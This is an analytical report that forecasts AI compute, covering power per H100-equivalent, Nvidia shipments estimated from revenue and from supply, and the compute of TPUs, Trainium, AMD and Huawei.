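A chip's rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), is roughly the most it can draw continuously. NVIDIA lists up to 700 watts for the H100's generation, 1,200 for Blackwell and 1,400 for Blackwell Ultra. The rack also powers CPUs, switches and storage. The facility needs more power for cooling and the network between racks, and it loses some in converting and distributing electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses.

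NVIDIA's *Hardware* puts one GB200 rack at about 120 kilowatts. A group of eight racks with its networking and management equipment needs 1.2 megawatts, or 150 kilowatts per rack, according to NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4 at peak load, which brings the total to 210 kilowatts per rack.

| GB200, counted at | Kilowatts per package | FP8 teraflops per watt | Watts per H100e |
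|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1.20 | 4.2 | 475 |
| Rack | 1.67 | 3.0 | 660 |
| Rack plus network | 2.08 | 2.4 | 825 |
| Facility | 2.92 | 1.7 | 1,150 |

Epoch AI reaches the same facility total by multiplying chip power by 2.44, the product of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building. The server factor implies that a rack draws 132 kilowatts, slightly more than Nvidia's approximate figure.

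The multipliers differ between systems. For H100 servers, Epoch AI multiplies GPU power by 1.82 before adding cooling. The same chip can also need more power in a different rack. According to NVIDIA, a rack of smaller servers with 64 Rubin GPUs needs about 225 kilowatts, or 3.5 kilowatts per GPU, compared with 3.2 in the 72-GPU rack.

Three formulas convert between power and compute:

Watts per H100e = rack watts × network factor × PUE ÷ (packages per rack × H100e per package).

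H100e = facility gigawatts × 10⁹ ÷ watts per H100e.

Facility gigawatts = H100e × watts per H100e ÷ 10⁹.

### Four products compared

Lenovo Press lists the GB300 rack with a TDP of 135 kilowatts and a peak of up to 155, while GIGABYTE lists it at up to 140. NVIDIA rates the Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting, MaxP. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* uses the same number, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows up to 240.

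Rubin's chip power is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* describes an increase from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which Nvidia has not published. Spheron, a cloud company, traces widely repeated rack figures of 190 and 230 kilowatts to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. The chip and rack figures are consistent, since 72 chips at 1.8 kilowatts each in the 190-kilowatt rack, or at 2.3 in the 230-kilowatt rack, leave 60 to 64 kilowatts for everything else. The lower chip figure may therefore describe MaxQ, the setting with the best performance per watt.

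| | Chip power | Server or rack power per package | FP8 teraflops per watt, chip | FP8 teraflops per watt, rack | FP16 teraflops per watt, rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.7 kW | 1.27 kW | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| GB200 | 1.2 kW | 1.67 kW | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| GB300 | 1.4 kW | 1.88 kW | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.33 |
| Rubin | 2.3 kW, reported | 3.15 kW | 7.6 | 5.6 | 1.27 |

At the rack level, FP8 efficiency rose 1.9-fold from the H100 to the GB200, fell by 11% with the GB300, then rose 2.1-fold with Rubin. The drop is only 2% if the GB200 rack draws 132 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis attributes the GB300's higher chip power to its larger memory stacks, which don't raise the FP8 rating. In FP16, Rubin is slightly less efficient than the GB300.

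Delivered efficiency can change differently from rated efficiency. The GB300 trains up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, which would mean up to 1.4 times the work per watt, even though its rated efficiency is lower. Rubin's median speedup in the November training tests was 1.5 times, while its rated rack power rose 1.7 times, which implies about a tenth less training work per watt at launch. On DeepSeek-V3, Rubin was twice as fast, which implies about a fifth more work per watt. Neither comparison uses measured power, and Rubin's software should improve.

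### The measured trend

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. In 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated that efficiency doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year.

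Nvidia's progress from the H100 to Rubin matches the 40% trend only under favorable assumptions. Over about four years, FP8 efficiency grew 37% a year at the rack and 28% at the chip, while FP16 efficiency grew 13% a year at the rack and 5% at the chip. The chip-level FP16 rate is the most comparable to Rahman's figures for individual chips, which include 1.4 FP16 teraflops per watt for the H100 and 2.1 for Meta's 2024 MTIA accelerator. Rubin reaches about 1.7, still below MTIA.

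Much of the FP8 gain came from changes that Nvidia will struggle to repeat, such as Rubin's wider tensor cores for low-precision formats. Nvidia also reduced the share of power used outside the GPUs. Total server power was 1.82 times GPU power with the H100, and rack power is about 1.37 times GPU power with Rubin. That ratio can't fall below 1, and the remaining CPUs and switches are necessary.

The Rubin Ultra announcement is not reliable evidence of another large gain either. The original 600-kilowatt rack would have delivered about 8.4 FP8 teraflops per watt, 1.5 times Rubin's figure. But 600 kilowatts allows only 1.04 kilowatts per die, compared with 1.58 in today's Rubin rack, for dies of about the same speed. Nvidia announced the 600-kilowatt figure before the reported increase in Rubin's power, so it is probably out of date. A two-die Rubin Ultra with more memory could easily lose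 a little efficiency, as the GB300 did.

A forecast should therefore hold rated FP8 efficiency roughly flat from Rubin to Rubin Ultra. For 2028 to 2030, growth by a factor of 1.25 a year seems a reasonable central assumption, with 1.1 as a low case and Rahman's 1.4 as a high one.

### The power assumption in *AI 2027*

Dean assumed that data center power per H100e would fall from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 1.0 in 2024, 0.75 in 2025, 0.70 in 2026 and 0.55 in 2027, an average efficiency gain of 24% a year. Dean also assumed a 35% yearly gain in "chip efficiency", but that refers to performance per unit of chip area, so it can't be used to project FLOP per watt.

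The early figures look too low for whole facilities. An H100 server alone needs 1.27 kilowatts per GPU, almost exactly Dean's total for 2023. Adding the network and a PUE of 1.4 gives 2.0 kilowatts. The total is still about 1.5 kilowatts with no extra network equipment and the PUE of 1.14 that Epoch AI cites for specialized AI facilities in 2023.

Dean's 0.75 kilowatts per H100e for 2025 is also close to the chip-only figure implied by estimates of chips sold. Epoch AI put the combined chip power of its January 2026 total, more than 15 million H100e, at over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.67 kilowatts per H100e. Its later power estimate multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover the rest of the facility, which gives about 1.7 kilowatts per H100e.

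By 2027, however, the assumption of 0.55 kilowatts per H100e fits new hardware well. Rubin needs about 0.57 kilowatts per H100e at the facility level, using the same network factor and PUE. A GB300 needs 1.2 kilowatts, so the assumption would still be too low for a mixed fleet. Dean underestimated how much power the older chips needed, and therefore how much efficiency could still improve.

### What one gigawatt holds

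Suppose a site has 1 gigawatt for everything, including cooling. With a network factor of 1.14 and a PUE of 1.4, each GB300 rack takes 135 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 215 kilowatts. The site holds about 4,640 racks, or 334,000 packages. At 2.53 H100e each, that is 0.84 million H100e.

A Rubin rack needs 227 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 362 kilowatts. At that power, the site holds only 2,760 racks, or 199,000 packages, but each package counts as 8.8 H100e, so the total is 1.76 million H100e.

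Two published site designs fit more Rubins into a gigawatt:

| Rubin site design | Kilowatts per package | Packages in 1 GW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rated power, as above | 5.0 | 199,000 | 1.8 million |
| Supermicro's blueprint | 4.3 | 230,000 | 2.0 million |
| Nvidia's design with MaxLPS | 2.5 | 400,000 | 3.5 million |

Supermicro's blueprint allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 GPUs. NVIDIA's much denser 100-megawatt design uses MaxLPS, a system that caps GPU power and moves unused allowance between racks. This works because the racks rarely all need their maximum power at once. According to NVIDIA, MaxLPS can fit up to 40% more GPUs into a site with cooling water at 45°C, but the potential gain is smaller for training than for inference.

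The 3.5 million H100e in the last row is a sum of peak ratings, and the site could not run all its GPUs at that peak continuously. It allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, but the chip alone is reportedly rated at 2.3, which leaves only 0.2 kilowatts for CPUs, network and cooling. A training forecast should use 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e per gigawatt. Power also affects ownership cost. The earlier estimate of $13,900 per H100e assumed 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, and at 5 kilowatts it would be about $15,500.

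### Deals quoted in gigawatts

A gigawatt of GB300 chips is 1.8 million H100e if the gigawatt covers only the chips' TDP, but 0.84 million if it covers the whole facility. Power can also be measured for all the computing equipment, excluding the building's overhead. For 96 data centers, Epoch AI estimates 15.1 gigawatts by that measure and 19.6 gigawatts including the building. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

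Converting a deal into a chip count can add a further factor of two in uncertainty. *OpenAI and Nvidia's $100B AI plan will require power* reports that in September 2025 Huang equated OpenAI's planned 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems with 4 to 5 million GPUs. Nvidia was then counting each die as a GPU. If Huang was doing the same, the plan comes to 2 to 2.5 million packages at 4 to 5 kilowatts each, which agrees well with Rubin at full power. If he was counting packages, the plan comes to 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per package, close to the MaxLPS design. If all the chips were Rubins, the plan would provide 18 to 22 million H100e if he meant dies and 35 to 44 million if he meant packages.

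Much of the announced power also doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, was on course to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. Only 0.3 gigawatts were operating at the time. A forecast needs to account for when each part of the contracted capacity will start running and which chips are likely to be available then.

The chips in a building can also change during its life. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates this site has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of power for computing, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100e would fall from 1.19 to 0.44 kilowatts. The added compute would need only 0.22 kilowatts per H100e, which suggests the projection includes replacing older TPUs as well as adding new ones.

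### China's share in two units

*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI development, puts China's share of world AI compute at 11.5% when measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese accelerators need more power for the same rated performance. The two shares imply that China's installed hardware uses about 2.5 times as many watts per H100e as the rest of the world's.

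The choice of unit changes how China compares with Europe. *Europe 2031* gives Europe roughly 5% of world compute measured in gigawatts, so China appears to have more than twice as much. In H100e the two are about level, because Europe uses the same efficient chips as the United States. By 2031 the scenario has China at 15% of the power and Europe slightly above 5%. If the efficiency gap stayed the same, China's share of H100e would be only about 7%.

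*Europe 2031* nevertheless uses gigawatts because policymakers have to plan power grids and because it mainly compares Europe with the United States. Both are good reasons, but they don't apply to a forecast of how large a model China could train.

Shares in different units can also seem to agree by accident. Dean's projected Chinese share of around 12% is almost the same as the 11.5% in *Europe 2031*, but it is measured in H100e. It also includes chips that Chinese companies probably use in other countries, so part of the difference from 5% comes from counting users instead of owners.

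## Estimating how many accelerators Nvidia will ship

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has sold. In November 2026 it called Vera Rubin's launch the fastest in its history without giving a shipment count or an average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Forecasters estimate shipments either by dividing Nvidia's revenue by its prices or by working out how many chips the factories can make.

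### Dividing revenue by price

Epoch AI's model uses the first method, for each quarter and each product:

packages = data center revenue × compute share × hardware share × product share ÷ average revenue per package

The compute share removes networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately. Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

| Nvidia fiscal year | Data center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
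|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| 2026, first three quarters | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

The hardware share excludes revenue from software and rented computing, and Epoch AI puts it at 95% to 99%. The product share comes mostly from remarks on earnings calls. Nvidia said, for example, that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025. At Epoch AI's central price of $37,000, that is about 300,000 packages.

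Price is the hardest input to estimate. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but most buyers get theirs from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which buy the chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's average revenue per package is therefore between the price of a chip and the price of a server. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this.

Huang's disclosure of shipments through October 2025 gives a rare check on the model. Both columns exclude chips made for China.

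| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper packages | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell packages | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Total in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million |

The model underestimates Blackwell by 15% but total compute by only 8%. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, set Blackwell prices too high, or left out sales of cheaper Blackwell versions. Moving the revenue from the 300,000 extra Hoppers to Blackwell would close about half the gap. Changing the price alone would close the gap only if the average Blackwell cost about $33,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200.

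### Counting what the factories can make

The supply method starts from the scarcest input, because a shortage of any one input limits how many accelerators Nvidia can ship. For example, seven million Rubin packages need 14 million working processor dies, 56 million HBM stacks and enough packaging capacity to join them.

Dean's version for *AI 2027* measures output in silicon area, which avoids having to decide what counts as a chip:

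H100e produced = chip area × performance per unit of area

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area, in millions of H100-sized chips | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |

Area grows about 1.65 times a year and performance per area 1.35 times, so production grows about 2.25 times.

The 1.65 is Dean's assumed yearly doubling of packaging and HBM capacity, divided by 1.2 to account for harder manufacturing. TSMC had expanded its advanced packaging capacity 2.5-fold in 2024 and planned growth of 1.6 times a year through 2026, while SK Hynix projected 1.6-fold growth in HBM demand. Doubling is faster than the 1.6-fold growth each supplier expected, but dividing by 1.2 nearly removes the difference.

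The 1.35 figure is a historical trend from Epoch AI. Dean checked it against the Rubin design expected at the time. A chip with six times the H100's FP16 speed and 2.4 times its area would be 2.5 times as fast per unit of area, which is about what the trend predicts over three years.

Dean's clearest mistake was to forecast that wafer supply was very unlikely to limit production through 2027, because AI chips would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's combined 5- and 3-nanometer capacity. But Rubin's dies are made only on the 3-nanometer lines, so spare 5-nanometer capacity can't be used for them. By March 2026, Patel and colleagues were describing the 3-nanometer lines as a cap on accelerator supply.

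Dean expected performance per unit of area to reach 2.5 times that of the H100. Using Dean's area figure, Rubin reaches 1.7 times in FP16 and 3.7 times in FP8. The emphasis on packaging and memory has held up better, because both were still delaying Rubin in November 2026.

### What Nvidia's guidance implies

NVIDIA's revenue was $96.2 billion and then $115.8 billion in the two quarters to October 2026. It expects $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, in the quarter ending in January. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), the forecast assumes no data center compute revenue from China, and the quarter has an extra week. Because of that week, revenue per week would rise only 4%, while quarterly revenue would rise 12%.

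If Nvidia's revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 was about $81 billion, on the trend between the neighboring quarters, revenue for the full year would be roughly $423 billion, including about $390 billion from data centers. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which is close to calendar 2027, from 70% to 75%. That implies revenue of about $740 billion, including $680 billion from data centers.

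Huang's spring 2026 figure of over $1 trillion is much less useful. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Sees Compute Revenue Exploding to $1 Trillion in Just Two Years* reports that it covers revenue for 2025 through 2027 and is double an earlier projection of $500 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue was about $193 billion in fiscal 2026. If it is $390 billion in fiscal 2027, only $417 billion of the trillion is left for the following year, which would be growth of 7%. The newer guidance puts the three-year total near $1.27 trillion. Huang called the $1 trillion estimate conservative, and it is best read as a floor.

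Converting this revenue into a number of packages requires more assumptions. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from other data center customers, but this split by customer doesn't separate chips from networking. Oreskovic's *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (2026) reports that Nvidia had postponed the detailed quarterly filing by some weeks, so it wasn't yet available. Assuming a compute share of 82% and a hardware share of 97%, both in line with the past, leaves $310 billion for 2026 and $541 billion for 2027.

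For Blackwell, Epoch AI's central GB300 price of $43,000 will do. Morgan Stanley's $55,000 for Rubin is probably too low for this purpose, because its GB300 chip price, about $35,000, is also well below Epoch AI's. Scaling Rubin up in the same proportion gives $68,000. With Rubin at a sixth of the revenue in 2026 and 85% in 2027 (the invented shares used earlier for costs), the results are:

2026: 0.76 million Rubins + 6.0 million Blackwells = 6.8 million packages.

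2027: 6.8 million Rubins + 1.9 million Blackwells = 8.7 million packages.

Revenue grows 75%, but units grow only 28%, because most of the increase comes from selling more expensive chips. If Nvidia raises Rubin's price by 15%, the 2027 estimate falls to 7.8 million units.

### Nomura's estimates

In November 2026, the Japanese bank Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for Rubin and Rubin Ultra from 2.02 million units to 1.63 million, a fall of 19%, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*. Nomura blamed poor yields of HBM4 (the memory Rubin uses), limited packaging capacity at TSMC and the cooling that denser racks need. Its estimate for NVL72 racks fell only from 62,000 to 60,000 for 2026, and rose from 66,000 to 75,000 for 2027. The two-year total went up, so Nomura sees a delay rather than a loss of demand.

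Nomura's 1.63 million units are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales if they are packages sold in 2026. At $68,000 each, they would bring in $111 billion. Rubin earned almost $20 billion in the quarter to October, so to reach that total it would have to provide nearly all of Nvidia's compute revenue in the next quarter. Nomura may be counting dies, which would make 815,000 packages. It may also be counting chips that have been packaged but have not yet reached a customer in a finished rack. Until the definition is clear, the rack figures are safer to use. Sixty thousand racks hold 4.3 million packages, which must include Blackwells, and 75,000 racks hold 5.4 million.

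Nomura reportedly also expects server units to rise 54% and revenue 143% in 2027, with units up only 3% in 2028. These rates probably cover more than NVL72 servers, since Nomura's NVL72 count rises 25%, and they can't describe all of Nvidia's revenue if the company's guidance is right. But they imply that revenue per server rises 58%, close to the 57% increase in average price that a shift to Rubin would produce at Morgan Stanley's rack prices, with the same invented shares as above. The 3% for 2028 is harder to check and is the most pessimistic unit forecast here.

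### Why the methods disagree

This estimate converts Dean's forecast into packages by assuming that Nvidia keeps the 60% share of production that Dean gave it for 2024. It counts a Blackwell as two H100-sized chips and a Rubin as 2.4. It also assumes that area grows by a factor of 1.25 in 2028, as Dean expected once wafers became the limit.

| Nvidia packages | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
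| Revenue method | 6.8 million | 8.7 million | no guidance |
| Supply method | 4.7 million | 6.5 million | 7.8 million |
| Nomura's NVL72 racks × 72 | 4.3 million | 5.4 million | not used |

Nomura's row is a little low because it leaves out Nvidia's smaller servers. Part of the remaining gap arises because Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ends a month after calendar 2026 and has 53 weeks, which adds perhaps 8% when sales are doubling annually.

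Price probably explains more. If NVL72 racks hold 90% of the accelerators Nvidia sells, Nomura's count implies 4.8 million packages in 2026 and revenue of about $65,000 per package, compared with the $46,000 average in the revenue calculation. Some increase is likely because memory costs have risen. Nvidia also now sells more standalone CPUs, which add to compute revenue but not to the accelerator count.

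Rental prices also suggest that supply, not demand, was limiting the number of chips. On Nvidia's November call, according to Eastmoney's transcript, Kress said that some customers were renewing Hopper rentals at up to twice the original price and that B300 rental prices had risen more than 60% since launch. When supply is the limit, extra demand raises prices first, so the revenue method overestimates the number of chips if it uses last year's prices. In 2025, however, it underestimated the number of Blackwells.

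The supply method does not depend on prices, but it does depend on knowing which input is scarce and how fast suppliers will expand. Dean made the forecast in April 2025, and suppliers have since had a year and a half to respond to very large orders. The forecast's 2026 figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

An estimate between the two seems sensible, at about 5.5 million packages in 2026 and 7 million in 2027. With the product mix from the revenue calculation, these are equivalent to about 18 million and 52 million H100e in FP8. Compute nearly triples, while the number of packages grows by about a quarter. Using the lowest and highest rows instead gives 14 to 22 million H100e in 2026 and 40 to 64 million in 2027.

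The 2027 figure also depends on a few very large buyers. Nomura links its higher rack forecast to SpaceX, which plans to expand computing capacity from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to more than 13 a year later. At 362 kilowatts per Rubin rack, 10 extra gigawatts would take about 27,600 racks, more than a third of Nomura's total. If SpaceX fell behind, other customers would probably buy many of those racks, provided they had somewhere to put them.

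### From 2028 to 2030

Nvidia has given no revenue guidance for calendar 2028, but its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At a gross margin of 72.5%, the $740 billion of revenue expected in fiscal 2028 would cost about $204 billion to produce, and the January quarter's revenue would cost about another $37 billion. That leaves roughly $150 billion of commitments for after fiscal 2028, about three-quarters of that year's production cost. Some of it may be for 2029 or 2030, since the agreements run to the end of the decade, but Nvidia also has time to order more.

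Suppliers other than Kinsus also plan to expand, including Amkor, Ibiden and Unimicron, according to TechPowerUp. These companies package and test chips or make substrates, so their expansion would ease a packaging shortage but do little for a wafer shortage.

Assuming 15% growth in 2028, between Nomura's 3% and Dean's 25%, Nvidia would ship about 8 million packages. If nearly all are Rubins or two-die Rubin Ultras with the same FP8 speed, they would add 70 million H100e. Compute shipments would then grow by only a third, after nearly tripling the year before, because the switch from Blackwell to Rubin is a one-time gain.

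No public guidance or order book exists for 2029 and 2030, so the forecast has to rely on the supply method. It's best to project silicon area and account for Feynman's performance separately. Counted in Rubin-sized packages, so that a Feynman with twice the silicon counts as two, shipments reach 10 million in 2029 and 12.5 million in 2030 if they grow 1.25 times a year. In the low case, they grow 1.05 times a year and reach 8.8 million in 2030. In the high case, they grow 1.5 times a year and reach 18 million, which would require TSMC to add leading-edge wafers much faster than Dean assumed.

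The revenue method can still test whether customers could pay for the forecast shipments. At 2027's revenue per package, the central path would bring Nvidia's data center business about $1.2 trillion in 2030, and about $3 trillion in total from 2028 through 2030. In November, Kress put the cloud industry's entire backlog of signed orders at $2.5 trillion, up from $2 trillion three months earlier, and those contracts also have to cover buildings, power and other makers' chips. So even the central path depends on considerable demand that customers haven't yet signed for.

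## Adding Google, Amazon, AMD and Chinese accelerators

A forecast built only on Nvidia's roadmap leaves out more than a third of the world's AI compute. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) relays Epoch AI's January estimate that Nvidia accounted for a little over 60% of the total, with Google and Amazon providing most of the rest. Voronoi gives newer figures, for shipments in the last quarter of 2025:

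| | H100e shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Leaving out the other makers would also misidentify the company with the most compute. Epoch AI finds that Google held the most at the end of 2025, because of the TPUs it designs itself. The table omits smaller makers such as Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras, which Epoch AI thinks probably account for less than 10% of the world's stock.

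### What the other makers have announced

AMD and Huawei publish roadmaps that resemble Nvidia's. Google and Amazon mostly announce a chip when it is close to production.

| Product | Maker's date | FP8 per package | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | available since November 2025 | 4.6 PF | 2.3 |
| Google TPU 8t | announced April 2026, "coming soon" | about 6.3 PF | 3.2 |
| Google TPU 8i | announced April 2026, "coming soon" | about 5 PF | 2.6 |
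| Google TPU 8i Max | "coming soon" | about 10 PF | 5.1 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | available since December 2025 | 2.5 PF | 1.3 |
| Amazon Trainium4 | no date | at least 7.5 PF | 3.8 |
| AMD MI400 series | 2026 | 20 PF | 10.1 |
| AMD MI500 series | 2027 | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1 PF | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | late 2027 | 2 PF | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 4 PF | 2.0 |

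Amazon's ratings date from December 2025, AMD's from June 2025 and Huawei's from September 2025, so any of the later products may have changed since. The FP8 figures for Google's 8t and 8i are half the FP4 ratings in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* says the 8i Max doubles the 8i's compute and fits twice the silicon into a rack, so it may provide no more compute per wafer than the 8i.

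The same page advertises nearly three times as much compute per pod (a linked group of thousands of chips) for the 8t as for Ironwood. This compares an 8t pod's 121 exaflops in FP4, from 9,600 chips at 12.6 petaflops each, with an Ironwood pod's 42.5 exaflops in FP8. When both are measured in FP8, the 8t pod has about 1.4 times the compute.

Google's launch dates also need to be moved earlier, not later like Nvidia's. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that production shipments of the 8i began in the quarter that ended on August 2, although Google Cloud's product page lists it as "coming soon". Google can install large numbers of a chip for its own use before anyone else can rent one, so the date to enter for a TPU is when Broadcom starts shipping it.

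Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has less compute per package than the current 910C. The 910C does roughly 1.5 to 1.6 petaops in INT8, or 0.78 H100e, compared with 0.5 H100e for the 950. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, the Ascend 970 will arrive in late 2028 and be slower in FP8 than the B200, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2024.

### TPUs, from Broadcom's accounts

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it makes, but it buys them from Broadcom, which reports its AI chip revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates TPU production from that revenue. Because the revenue includes networking chips, the first step is to separate out the custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs.

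| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue | $12.2 billion | $20 billion |
| XPU revenue | $8–8.5 billion | about $13 billion |
| Google's part | $7–7.5 billion | about $12 billion |

For 2024, Epoch AI could subtract the spending of Meta, the other main customer, almost exactly. Meta had to disclose the $987 million it spent with Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that Google accounted for roughly 90% of XPU revenue. Google's capital spending grew about 75% that year. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12 to $13 billion.

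The second step is to estimate the chip's price, which Epoch AI does from its production cost and Broadcom's margin. A v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at a 65% margin, so the margin alone can change the estimated chip count by more than 40%. Epoch AI uses a price of $12,000, but one semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

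The product mix matters even more for the number of chips. At Epoch AI's prices, $12 billion buys 1 million v7s or 2.9 million of the smaller v6e. Total compute depends on the mix much less, because the v7 costs about three times as much as the v6e and has four times the performance by Google's ratings. Google tends to switch a production line from one chip to the next with little overlap, so a forecaster who assumes a gradual transition like Nvidia's will get the quarterly mix wrong.

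### The Trainium2 correction

Amazon designs Trainium largely for one customer, the AI developer Anthropic, and until February 2026 it had not said how many it had installed. Epoch AI therefore started from buildings. Using satellite images and statements from Amazon, it estimated that a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and a site in Madison, Mississippi, about 320,000. To get from these two sites to a total, it needed two more numbers:

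total = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)

Epoch AI put the first share at 70% to 85%, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of how much capacity Anthropic had before the sites opened. The second, 60% to 90%, was a rough guess. In early January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million chips.

Amazon reported "1.4 million chips landed" in its quarterly results on February 5 and said "over 1.4 million" on its earnings call. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure could describe early February or the end of December. Epoch AI suggests error bars of about 10% to account for these ambiguities. Epoch's earlier estimate had been about 1.8 times too high.

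The count of 1.03 million at the two sites may well have been right. If so, Amazon's figure implies that the sites held 74% of all Trainium2s, close to the highest combination Epoch AI considered plausible. Dividing the count by the lowest value of each share gives almost exactly 2.5 million, Epoch AI's earlier central estimate. When Epoch AI later ran the formula as a simulation on the same evidence, it got a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

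Error bars for a maker that discloses nothing should be wider than the ones forecasters usually publish. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. For its Trainium estimate of 2.5 million chips, that would give a range of 1.7 to 3.8 million, which misses the true number. Epoch AI had warned that Trainium was its least certain estimate. Its estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell, where it had revenue to work from, was off by only about 15%, based on Huang's disclosure.

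The error bars should also extend further above the estimate than below it, because chips at identified sites set a fairly firm minimum and nearly all the uncertainty is about chips nobody has located. A second method would have helped. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2s for that year, and SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was four times that of 2024. Together these give about 1.4 million chips over the two years.

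The correction hardly affected the world total. The 1.1 million Trainium2s removed, at 0.66 H100e each, come to 0.7 million H100e, less than 5% of the 15 million that Epoch AI reported in January. Removing them would have raised Nvidia's share from 60% to about 63%. The same error could have been serious in a forecast of Anthropic's compute.

Epoch AI's Amazon total may now be too low because it leaves out Trainium3. Morgan Stanley's old forecast was for 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025, which would add about a quarter to the compute of Amazon's Trainium2 stock.

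### AMD's revenue and its gigawatt deals

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct accelerators and server CPUs together. Epoch AI separates them using AMD's statements that Instinct brought in over $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024 and over $5 billion in the full year. It estimates Instinct revenue of $1.7 to $2.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. If all of that came from packages sold at $25,000 each, AMD shipped 68,000 to 96,000 of them. The 226,000 H100e in the following quarter would be about 90,000 MI355Xs, so the two figures agree reasonably well.

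AMD's revenue excludes chips that it has agreed to supply but not yet delivered. In October 2025, AMD and OpenAI announced a plan to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several years, with the first gigawatt starting in the second half of 2026 on the MI450, part of the MI400 series. If an MI450 needs as much power as a Rubin, about 5 kilowatts including facility overhead, a gigawatt would power 200,000 packages, or 2 million H100e. At its late-2025 rate, AMD would need more than two years to ship that much compute.

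That is a reason to count only the parts of such a deal that have a date, and check them against AMD's results. Even at the MI355X's price, 200,000 packages would bring in $5 to $6 billion, at least as much as Instinct's revenue in 2024. Deliveries on that scale would be obvious in AMD's accounts within a quarter or two.

### Conflicting counts for Huawei

Huawei publishes neither shipments nor AI chip revenue, so Epoch AI relies on outside analysts. For 2024, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both put the older 910B at 450,000 units, and the Chinese outlet 36kr at about 400,000. The Financial Times reported only 200,000. The estimates for 2025 differ in other ways:

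| Source | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | 230,000 for the 910C alone |
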